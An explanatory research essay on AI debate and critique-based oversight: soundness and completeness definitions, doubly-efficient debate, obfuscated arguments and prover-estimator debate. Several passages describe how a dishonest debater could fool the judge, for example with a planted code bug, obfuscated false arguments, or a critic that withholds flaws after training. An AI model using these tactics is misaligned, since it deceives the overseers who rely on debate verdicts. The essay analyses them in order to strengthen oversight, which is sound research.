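The distinction between NP and coNP matters when a model has to convince a judge. If the judge can check critiques, "x is flawed" is an NP claim and "x is good" is a coNP claim, so the certificate is a critique that supports rejecting x. The distinction doesn't matter for an oracle that can always tell whether a flaw exists, since the judge can reverse its answer to learn whether x is free of flaws.

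Saunders and colleagues also use the label "NP/co-NP" for the problems models can solve when people train them by evaluating their outputs. They explain that such models find solutions and humans verify them. The certificate here is the solution, and it supports approving the output. The label therefore doesn't show whether a model that finds nothing has failed to prove an output good or failed to prove it bad.

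*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by requiring both kinds of proof. It considers questions in both classes at a given level of the hierarchy, so that a debater can defend whichever answer is correct. At level 1, every "yes" and every "no" would have a short certificate, as in primality testing. Every correct program would then need a short proof of correctness, which nobody can guarantee exists. If the debate may have polynomially many turns, the requirement excludes no additional questions in theory, because a question is in PSPACE exactly when its opposite is.

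### Deciding a question and accepting an output

The classes in the hierarchy contain questions, not outputs. Irving and colleagues' theorem is about whether a question q belongs to some set, and ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) is a statement about q alone. Here x serves only to show that the answer is "yes". But the user of a policy wants x itself, because x is the code they will run.

Suppose q is the question "is there a correct function for searching a sorted list?". The true answer is "yes", as Bloch's repaired version shows. Alice submits the version with the overflow bug, and Bob misses the bug. The judge answers "yes", so the debate has decided q correctly, but the user has received a function that crashes on very long lists.

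If Bob finds the bug instead, the judge's verdict is "no". This is the right decision about Alice's function but the wrong answer to q, because a correct function does exist. It doesn't violate the completeness condition, which covers only an Alice who follows the honest strategy and submits a correct function. Assuming that the judge makes no mistakes, there are five cases:

| Does a good answer exist? | Alice's x | Bob's objection | Verdict on q | Decision about x |
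|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Good | No valid one exists | "Yes": correct | Accepted: correct |
| Yes | Flawed | Found | "No": wrong | Rejected: correct |
| Yes | Flawed | Missed | "Yes": correct | Accepted: wrong |
| No | Flawed | Found | "No": correct | Rejected: correct |
| No | Flawed | Missed | "Yes": wrong | Accepted: wrong |

The two ways of counting can give very different results. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, the judge upheld critiques against 85 of the 100 flawed outputs and 18 of the 900 good ones. Suppose each output answered a different request and every request had a good answer. The scheme made 33 wrong decisions about outputs (15 missed flaws and 18 false alarms). But it gave 103 wrong verdicts on whether a good answer exists, because it answered "no" whenever the judge upheld a critique. If the critic had stayed silent, the scheme would have made 100 wrong decisions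 about outputs but given no wrong verdicts.

The two counts agree under optimal play, because Alice submits a good answer whenever one exists. They differ when she can't find it or prefers a bad answer, which are the cases oversight is meant to handle.

In complexity theory, such tasks are better described as search problems, where the aim is to find an x rather than to say whether one exists. *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (2021) studies one such problem, which *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) calls Range Avoidance. Given a circuit that turns n bits into a longer string of m bits, the task is to find an m-bit string that the circuit never outputs. As *The Hardest Explicit Construction* explains, such a string must exist because the circuit has fewer possible inputs than there are m-bit strings.

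With 100 input bits and 101 output bits, for example, there are 2^100 inputs and 2^101 possible strings, so the circuit never outputs at least half of the strings. This makes it trivial to decide whether such a string exists, but a particular string can still be wrong. The critic can show that it is wrong by giving an input for which the circuit outputs it, and the judge can check this by running the circuit once. If the critic finds no such input, either the string is good or the critic has missed one among 2^100 possibilities.

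Critique-based oversight can be stated in the same way. Let R(q, x) mean that H(q, x, y) is "yes" for every y. The policy must find an x for which R(q, x) is true, and the scheme must accept or reject the x it receives. Soundness limits how often the scheme accepts an x for which R(q, x) is false, and completeness limits how often it rejects an x for which R(q, x) is true.

Accepting the binary search with the overflow bug is now an error whether or not a better function exists. Whether the policy can find a good function becomes a separate question. Hammond and Adam-Day's programming example already has this form, since each input pairs a specification with a piece of code.

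Once x is fixed, the formula no longer needs "there is an x", and the remaining claim, that H(q, x, y) is "yes" for all y, is a coNP claim. In the critique game, the critic tries to prove the opposite, that some y makes H output "no". The critic has to find such a y both when the policy is the prover and the critic stands in for "for all y", and when the claim being tested is that x is flawed and the critic is itself the prover.

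Irving and colleagues' vacation debate is also a search task. The debate is there to stop Alice from naming a destination worse than the best one. It isn't needed to establish that a best one exists, since that follows if the judge can rank the destinations. Irving and colleagues add that, once training is over, users can take Alice's answer without running the debate. Those users then depend on what she learned from Bob's objections during training, and a flaw he never caught may well appear in her answers.

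Some outputs are yes-or-no answers, such as whether a company has broken a particular law. Then a wrong output is a wrong verdict, and theorems about deciding questions apply directly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for example, is about how few bits of a debate a judge has to read to decide a yes-or-no function correctly. For tasks with many possible outputs, Guan and colleagues define completeness and soundness for a claimed output, so accepting an incorrect output is an error by definition.

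Even with yes-or-no outputs, the error may not show up in training. In Lechner and colleagues' model, one debater proposes an answer and defends it against the other. The proposer makes a mistake when its answer differs from the true one, and takes a loss when the judge decides against its answer. If the answer is wrong and the other debater misses the decisive objection, the proposer makes a mistake without a loss. The debaters see the judge's decision but never the true answer, so the proposer incurs no penalty for the mistake.

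## What does soundness require when both debaters are called provers?

In both comparisons with the polynomial hierarchy, the policy was the only prover. Later papers on the theory of debate usually call both debaters provers. One argues for the claim under test, the other argues against it, and the judge is the verifier. This changes what soundness means, because the verifier now has an honest critic to help it against a dishonest prover.

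### Two honest strategies

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines debate for yes-or-no questions. L is the set of inputs whose answer is "yes". Prover A (Alice) argues that an input x is in L, and prover B (Bob) argues that it is not. The verifier V outputs 1 to accept Alice's claim and 0 to reject it. All three can consult an oracle that represents human judgement. When V consults it, a person has to answer, whereas Alice and Bob predict what a person would say.

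The protocol specifies an honest strategy for each prover, A and B, which runs in time P_time. V runs in time V_time and consults the oracle q times. The protocol decides L with completeness c and soundness s, where 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0, if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: if x is in L, V accepts with probability at least c when the honest A debates any B′ whatever.
- Soundness: if x is not in L, V accepts with probability at most s when any A′ whatever debates the honest B.

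The opponents A′ and B′ may use unlimited time. Since c is a success rate and s an error rate, the earlier notation would have ε_c = 1 − c and ε_s = s. The conditions differ from those for a single prover as follows:

| | One prover | Two competing provers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true (completeness) | The honest prover succeeds | The honest A succeeds against every B′ |
| Claim is false (soundness) | Every prover fails | Every A′ fails against the honest B |

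With one prover, soundness requires only that the verifier be honest, but with two, it also requires an honest Bob. If Bob is dishonest or incompetent, the definition sets no limit on how often V accepts false claims. Accepting an output when no critique succeeds also depended on an honest critic, but in debate the definition of soundness includes that requirement.

Reversing the claim under test matters less here than in the critique game. If the claim becomes "x is not in L", Bob argues for it and V's two verdicts swap. Completeness becomes 1 − s and soundness becomes 1 − c, but both conditions keep their form. With either claim, Alice has to be honest when x is in L, and Bob has to be honest when it is not.

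A second prover is useful because a person's judgement is not a mathematical formula. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem equating single-prover interactive proofs with PSPACE fails when the computation can query a black box, such as a human judge. Making two provers compete avoids this problem, but the protocol then relies on whichever prover is right.

### Competing provers before AI debate

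Computer scientists studied this arrangement long before anyone applied it to AI. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, trace it to the refereed games of Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, in which a verifier exchanges private messages with two provers that have unlimited computing power. The model assumes that the prover who is right follows the protocol. Feige and Kilian later showed that one round of such a game decides exactly the questions in PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, it decides exactly those in EXP, the questions a computer can answer in exponential time. In AI debate, the provers read each other's messages, and polynomially many turns decide only the questions in PSPACE.

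Kol and Raz also define both kinds of protocol for computing a function f whose value is 0 or 1. With one prover, the verifier must output either f(x) or a special symbol meaning that the prover broke the rules, with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the prover does. With two provers, the verifier must output f(x) itself with probability at least 1 − ε, provided one of them follows the protocol, though the verifier may not know which. A single dishonest prover can therefore usually do no worse than prevent an answer, but if both provers are dishonest, they may well get the verifier to accept a wrong one.

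This assumption lets the verifier use much less communication. An earlier single-prover protocol exchanged a number of bits proportional to the circuit's depth d, ignoring logarithmic factors. Kol and Raz's r-round protocol replaces d with its r-th root, so for a circuit of depth 10,000, two rounds reduce that factor to 100.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, applied the idea to clients who rent computing power. As in *Verde*, one honest server is enough. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype for Windows programs, tested on live cloud servers. It also gives a one-round protocol whose guarantee holds however much computing power a cheating server has, whereas all single-server one-round protocols known at the time had to assume a limit on that power.

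An honest server is easier to find than an honest Bob. The server only has to run the client's program and report the result, and a client can hire unrelated companies. Bob has to find the error in an argument that a capable opponent may have designed to hide it, and developers have to train a model to do this. If they use two copies of the same model, the copies are also less independent than two unrelated companies.

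### Counting primes with a Bob who slips

The prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues is a good way to see how much depends on Bob. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. Each turn halves the range that is still in dispute:

| Turn | Alice's claim | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob's correct choice |
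|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes in 0–15 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 3 primes in 8–15 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 2 primes in 12–15 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 1 prime in 14–15 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up at each turn and then tests whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 times 5, Alice loses.

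Suppose Bob points to 8–11 at the second turn. Alice's count for that range is correct, so she can tell the truth from then on. She says there are no primes in 8–9 and one in 10–11. If Bob follows the debate to 11, the judge confirms that 11 is prime and rules for Alice. The judge has made no mistake, because all the sums add up and the primality test is correct. But the judge has accepted that there are seven primes, because nobody examined the false count for 12–15.

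Bob cannot go back, so one wrong choice at any turn lets the lie escape. If he chooses correctly 99 per cent of the time, he catches the lie in about 82 per cent of debates about numbers up to a million, which take 20 turns. For numbers up to 2^64, which take 64 turns, he catches it in only about 53 per cent. If Alice gives the true total and true counts for the halves, she cannot lose, whatever Bob chooses. Completeness therefore holds even if Bob guesses at random, but soundness depends on his choosing correctly.

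### How long may Bob take?

Bob has to know the true count for at least one half to make the right choice every time. That is easy for numbers up to 15, but Irving and colleagues note that the best known algorithm for counting primes up to 2^n takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For 200-bit numbers, that is about 10^30 steps. If the definition sets no limit on P_time, a Bob who takes this long still counts as an honest strategy, even though nobody could run him.

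Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore propose doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest provers run in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster. Ideally, the verifier asks people the same number of questions however long the computation is.

In one debate protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and V checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, each honest prover needs time of order T log T. Soundness holds because, if Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps does not follow from the steps it uses, and an honest Bob can find it by running the computation himself.

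Bob has to name the step where Alice made the mistake, because V checks only the step he names. Suppose Alice writes 17 × 3 = 41 and then 41 + 9 = 50. Both results are wrong, but only the multiplication is a mistake. If Bob names the addition, V confirms that 41 + 9 is 50 and accepts the false answer.

People's judgements also differ, so a second protocol has Alice state how likely people are to say "yes" at each step that calls for judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study because she thinks it has a clear methodological flaw, and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would agree. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. If Bob never objects, V accepts Alice's answer.

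This protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5, so the verifier may accept a false claim in up to 40 per cent of debates even when Bob is honest. If the debate is repeated 101 times, and each debate independently has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the wrong verdict, the majority verdict is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. But repetition won't help if Bob overlooks the same false step every time.

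The theorem for this protocol further requires that small changes in people's judgements have a limited effect on the final answer, because otherwise the number of questions for human raters would not stay constant. The theorem also requires a complete argument that a person could check step by step, given enough time. Bob can then redo the work within the time limit, however much computing power Alice uses to construct a false argument.

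### What happens after training?

During training, Alice's reward is the probability that V accepts, and Bob's is the probability that V rejects. An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least c when the answer is "yes", and an honest Bob can expect at least 1 − s when it is "no". Both values are more than one half, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to justify training the two models against each other.

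Brown-Cohen and colleagues still run the debate after training, unlike Irving and colleagues, who would drop it, but no longer ask for human feedback. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob stops the debate or points out a flaw, so they now treat his silence as approval.

The soundness theorem covers this use only if the trained Bob behaves like the honest B in the definition. The theorem shows that some strategy would catch Alice's false claims, within a certain error rate and time limit, but not that training has found that strategy.

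Without the judge, the completeness guarantee is also in doubt. In the definition, Alice beats every B′ because V checks the objection B′ raises. In the caffeine example, raters would look at the study and might side with Alice. If users distrust Alice's output whenever Bob objects, a Bob who objects to everything will block every good output. Avoiding false alarms then depends on Bob's honesty as much as catching flaws does.

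*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes this gap explicit. It lists four claims that a developer would have to defend:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, meaning roughly that neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
- In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate will not drift upwards during deployment, given continued training.
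- A system with this error rate cannot cause unacceptable outcomes.

The first claim is about the models that training produced, and it is hard to check from debate results. If Bob loses, Alice may have been right, or Bob may have missed her mistake. Showing that he had no better strategy would require searching for one, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The second claim limits an average, so Bob could still miss one rare kind of flaw every time.

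### Does Bob know what Alice knows?

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) presents a protocol for arguments in which neither debater can locate the flaw. A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked, "What about when A knows where the flaw is but B doesn't?"

Irving replied that both debaters have access to the same heuristics, as they would if they were the same or similar language models. Gurkenglas answered that this might be a reasonable assumption but wasn't mentioned anywhere. Irving conceded that the authors hadn't stated it explicitly, because they had assumed for years that Alice and Bob had similar heuristics and computing power.

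Irving added that if Bob is similar to Alice and can see her thoughts or her context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. But this fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model, since she could then steer the argument in ways Bob can't defend against. For any result of this kind, he wrote, "you need some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant."

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 definition doesn't include Irving's condition. Alice may have unlimited computing power, and Bob doesn't need to know how she constructed her lie, because he can redo the computation and find the false step. Irving's condition matters when Bob cannot redo the work.

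Suppose Alice deliberately writes the binary search with the overflow bug, knowing that a very long list will make it crash. Bob has to discover this himself if he sees only the code, but if he can also read Alice's reasoning, he may find the list there, if she wrote it down. He still has to report it. Training rewards him for doing so, but after training nobody checks whether he has withheld anything.

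### Debate definitions in 2026

In February 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time* kept the requirement that one prover be honest. Both provers are all-powerful. One argues that a function has the value 0, and the other argues that it has the value 1. The debate works if, on every input, the prover who is right can force the correct verdict against any strategy the other uses.

If the judge is fixed and doesn't toss coins, one of the two provers always has a winning strategy, because the game is finite. The designer has to make sure that this prover is the one who is right, but a trained model may still not find the winning moves.

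In the same paper, an honest Bob saves the judge most of the work of checking a circuit. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob either accepts her computation or names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit of 2^20 gates, or about a million, the judge reads only 23 bits. Twenty bits identify Bob's gate, and the other three are Alice's values for its output and two inputs. If Bob names a correct gate in the middle of the circuit, those three values agree and the judge sides with Alice, even if another gate is wrong.

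*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) also defines soundness as a guarantee about an honest Bob. In the earlier prover-estimator protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues give him one fixed strategy that works against every Alice, as in the 2023 definition. This strategy also requires much less of him, because he no longer has to know which of her statements is false.

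In their protocol, Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and Bob chooses one of them at random. Suppose her claim is true if a majority of 99 research papers support it, and she says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one, even if he has read none of the papers.

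If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, a single lie could decide the majority, and Bob would have a one in 50 chance of picking it. The protocol therefore lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to individual errors, in which case Alice loses. Sensitivity, written ρ, is roughly 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Bob may object whenever ρ exceeds a limit set in advance.

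Alice may have to divide the chosen sub-claim repeatedly, for d levels, until a person can judge what remains. If ρ is at most 4 at each of five levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her claim. About 3,070 debates would give Bob a 95 per cent chance of catching a false claim. Checking every sub-claim instead would mean checking 99^5, or about 9.5 billion.

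Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it can only question human judges and not analyse how they reach their answers. If ρ is at least 4 at each of five levels, a checker that is right at least 95 per cent of the time needs at least 922 human judgements. In this proof they treat the judge and an honest Bob as a single checker, so the critic is again part of the verifier.

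For a rule as simple as a majority vote, Bob's strategy is so mechanical that developers could probably write it as an ordinary program instead of training a model. This Bob would be about as easy to trust as the honest server in refereed delegation. But he can only help with arguments that still hold despite a few errors, so random choices would not help in the prime-counting debate.

The same limit applies to testing code. If Alice divides the claim that a binary search works into one sub-claim for each possible input, ρ equals the number of inputs, and Bob can object at once even if the code is correct. Alice has a better chance with Bloch's repaired version, because she can defend the line that computes the halfway point with a short argument. If that argument has three steps and all of them must hold, ρ is 3. If any step is false, Bob has at least a one in three chance of choosing a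 false one at random.

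## When neither side can find the flaw, which kind of error is it?

An argument can be so long that neither debater can find its false step, even if both know the conclusion is false. The kind of error this causes depends on the default verdict. If the scheme accepts the argument unless Bob names a false step, it will accept a false claim, which is a soundness error. If it rejects every argument that might hide a false step, it will also reject long arguments that are correct, which is a completeness error.

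### A false step that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), use the term "obfuscated arguments" for arguments whose flaw neither side can find. They encountered such arguments in experiments where people debated physics problems in front of judges who had got at least one easier physics question wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know she is wrong. Alice argues that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these statements must be false, but if Bob could always tell which, he could factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If Alice keeps halving the range, as in the prime-counting debate, and Bob guesses each time, he has about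 a 1 in 2^1024 chance of reaching the smaller factor.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one is false. If Bob has to name the false step and can only guess, he is right 1 time in 100. He can truthfully tell the judge that one step is false, but the judge cannot check this. Checking ten steps at random would find the false one 10 per cent of the time. If 20 steps were false, ten random checks would find at least one about 90 per cent of the time.

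A judge can't reliably recognise such arguments by how they look, because a correct argument of 100 steps looks much the same. A dishonest Bob can say that the correct argument contains a false step but that he doesn't know where, just as an honest Bob would say about a false argument. Suppose the judge thinks the two cases equally likely, checks ten steps and finds nothing wrong. This always happens with the correct argument and happens 90 per cent of the time with the false one, so the judge should be only 53 per cent confident that the argument is correct.

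Barnes and Christiano looked for other differences between the false arguments and honest ones. The false arguments were long and depended on every step, but the same was true of many honest ones. Two honest physics arguments had about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. The false arguments also didn't reflect how anyone had reached the conclusion, but an expert who relies on intuition may also have to build a new argument for a layperson.

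Alice can produce an obfuscated argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second statement is false, and if A is false, the first one is. She can defend each of these in the same way, which gives four statements, exactly one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128, and each has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the false one.

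Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat a good debater. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so his failure to find a factor proves little, whereas the proof behind a primality test is much easier to check. They worry more about cases like the physics problems, where an expert may find an argument suspicious but be unable to explain why.

### How the default verdict changes the error

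Suppose Alice presents 1,000 arguments of 100 steps each. In 900 of them every step is correct. In the other 100, one step is false and neither debater can tell which. The claim under test is always that Alice's conclusion is right. Three rules for the judge give very different results:

| Rule | False arguments accepted (soundness errors) | Correct arguments rejected (completeness errors) | Steps checked |
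|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept unless Bob names a false step | About 99 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 1,000 |
| Reject if one false step could overturn the conclusion | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 0 |
| Check every step | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | Up to 100,000 |

The debaters know the same things under all three rules. The first two differ only in what the judge does when nobody can point to a false step. The third avoids both errors but loses the main advantage of debate, that the judge examines only a small part of the argument.

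Checking every step may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI's own reasoning can be short even when the version people can judge has too many steps for the AI to write out. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments only because Alice writes out every step.

This also weakens the comparison between debate and PSPACE, which assumes optimal play. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins. In that case, one debater might as well write a complete proof for the judge to check.

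### Why Pfau and Barnes call it a completeness problem

The safety case sketch for debate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to win, because in classic debate a debater who cannot identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. If Bob is honest but cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, he loses and the judge accepts a false claim.

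Jacob Pfau, a co-author of that sketch, described the problem differently in 2025, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about their new protocol. Beth Barnes had written that the protocol shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Pfau asked whether this was because she already knew that they "should only pose a problem for completeness", and Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. One question in the 2020 post was how to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The post did not deny that a judge could get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

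The two descriptions are compatible because they assume different default verdicts. UK AISI's account of classic debate matches the first row of the table, and Barnes's reply matches the second. Her description is useful for designing protocols, since a designer can always choose the safe rule and then ask how many honest arguments it excludes. But obfuscation can still do harm in a scheme that accepts whatever Bob fails to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) makes the same point about debates in which Bob picks the subclaim to examine. Such a debate either is unsound or has to examine every branch of the argument.

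### Making Alice find the error

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in that paper, relieves Bob of having to find the false step. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims. Bob gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
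3. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his estimates for the subclaims show an inconsistency in the direction she named, and loses if they point the other way.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate continues with that. At the last level, a person judges the chosen subclaim, and Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

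Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also gets a small initial reward that depends on how well Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

In the false argument with 100 steps, Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of zero. He also says that exactly one step is false and that each has a 99 per cent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She has to choose a step and say whether 99 per cent is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Saying it is too high gives the same average.

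Bob has never found the flaw, but Alice has gained nothing. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a program whose logic is all in one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without knowing where they are. Under the new rules, the reviewer only has to say so, and the programmer then has to show which of the reviewer's doubts are unreasonable, for example by supplying tests.

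If Alice had planted the flaw, she could choose a step she knew was correct and gain 0.01 every time. The theorem handles this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy when he makes his estimates, so the protocol relies on Bob knowing what Alice knows.

### What an honest Alice can expect

Alice now has to find an error in Bob's estimates even when she is honest. A dishonest Bob can spread a large error about the claim over so many subclaims that each estimate is only slightly wrong. Alice can win only if small errors about the subclaims don't add up to a large error about the claim.

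The stability condition limits this. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most δ in Bob's estimates for the subclaims can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρδ. In the debate about 99 research papers, ρ was roughly 4 if 66 of them supported Alice's claim. For an argument whose 100 steps must all hold, ρ is 100, because Bob can give each step a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and still reject the conclusion with certainty.

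If an argument has d levels of subclaims, the two guarantees are:

- Completeness: if Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff below p/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here p is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

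Only completeness requires stability. A false argument may be as unstable as Alice likes, and Bob can still keep her payoff low.

To see what this means in numbers, suppose there is one level of subclaims and the designers set the rewards for ρ = 4. The initial reward is then at most 1/16, or 0.0625, the consistency check is worth up to 1/4, and the judge's ruling is worth up to 1. Alice's average payoffs are:

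| Alice's argument | Bob's estimates | Initial reward | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct: 66 of 99 papers support it | All true | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Correct: 66 of 99 papers support it | 20% for the claim, truth about the papers | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Correct: 66 of 99 papers support it | 20% for the claim, about 79% for each supporting paper | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.206 | 0.2185 |
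| False: one of 100 steps is wrong | 0% for the claim, 99% for each step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct: all 100 steps must hold | 0% for the claim, 99% for each step | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first three rows, Bob does best by telling the truth. If he lies about the claim and then tells the truth about the papers, Alice points out the inconsistency. If he lies about the papers as well, the judge's ruling exposes him.

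In the last row, Alice does better by lying. Bob gives the same estimates for the correct 100-step argument as for the false one, and Alice receives only 0.01 instead of 0.0625. This is the completeness failure that Barnes had in mind. The designers could prevent it by setting the rewards for ρ = 100, but then they could guarantee an honest Alice a reward of only 1/10,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that such small differences in reward make training slow, because the useful signal appears in so few debates.

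### The correction of July 2026

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the 2025 version of the main theorem. The original defined stability using Bob's conditional probabilities, meaning his estimate for each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The revision uses marginal probabilities, his overall estimate for each subclaim.

The difference matters because Bob can link his errors. Suppose again that 66 of 99 papers support Alice's claim. If each of Bob's conditional probabilities is off by at most 1 per cent, the majority almost never disappears, because 17 of the supporting papers would have to fail together. But Bob can claim a 3.9 per cent chance that a random group of 17 supporting papers fails at once, making the conclusion false. His marginal probability for each paper is then off by only 1 per cent. Some of his conditional probabilities are badly wrong,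 but they apply so rarely that Alice has little chance to expose them.

The original definition required an error about the claim to be smaller than the errors about its subclaims, so ρ was below 1. Under the revised definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that Bob can overturn by changing answers to subclaims. Errors can therefore grow from one level to the next, which shrinks Alice's guaranteed payoff. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the payoff is 1 in 4^6, or 1 in 4,096.

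### Alice chooses first, and Bob wins on average

For completeness, Alice can commit to answering honestly before she knows anything about Bob, while for soundness her strategy must be fixed before Bob's is constructed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore analyse the game with Alice as leader and Bob as follower. The 2023 definition of debate was stronger because it required a single honest Bob whose strategy worked against every Alice.

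They recommend giving Bob several training updates for each update to Alice, so that he always plays close to his best reply. If Alice's strategy changes after training, the theorem guarantees that another suitable Bob exists, but the old one may no longer be good enough.

The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could distinguish them from the true answers. Those answers take too much computation to obtain, so the proof shows only that a fairly small program for Bob exists. The bound on the program's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The theorem therefore treats q as a small constant, and Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's only under that assumption.

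The soundness guarantee is also an average over questions. If Alice answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, she can earn at most 90 per cent of the honest payoff, plus the margin η. If she answers only one question in 1,000 falsely, she loses a tenth of a per cent of the honest payoff, and the margin could easily be larger than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove the judge can tell who is right on every question.

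The revised proof shows that Alice is wrong at most 5ε of the time once both debaters are close to their best strategies. Of this, 2ε covers questions for which Alice lacks a suitable argument, ε covers Bob's imperfect estimates, and 2ε covers imperfect training. If ε is 1 per cent, up to 5 per cent of answers could be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. This works only if Bob is well trained. In the table of payoffs, Alice earns more than three times as much when Bob lies as when he is honest, so a high payoff may mean only that Bob is playing badly.

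### How many honest arguments are stable?

Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. UK AISI likewise leaves the evidence for stability blank in its safety case. According to the safety case, the protocol returns no answer when stability fails, so it remains safe but is of little use if this happens for many of the relevant questions.

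Barnes was impressed by the technical work, but she doubted that the protocol solves the examples in the 2020 post and called the paper's title a bit misleading. She also objected that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. The 2026 revision allows such arguments in principle, but for an argument with 100 necessary steps, the guaranteed payoff is so small that the protocol has no clear advantage over choosing steps at random.

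Irving answered that stability is one of three requirements. The argument must also be compact, and Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Without the last condition, he wrote, one could rewrite any problem algebraically so that it had plenty of independent evidence that Alice might be unable to evaluate. He agreed with Barnes that the new result shouldn't greatly change views about obfuscation. He thought most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, and he hoped to run more debates with human participants.

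Barnes conceded that her honest debaters might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if every human judgement in an argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it, Alice can replace each judgement with a majority vote and obtain a stable argument.

However, this remedy can bring back the soundness error. Suppose the 66 papers supporting Alice's claim all use the same faulty dataset. The judge may confirm each paper's result, and the majority will look stable, but the conclusion can still be false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that safety then depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Only completeness requires stability, but this way of obtaining it makes soundness depend on an additional assumption.

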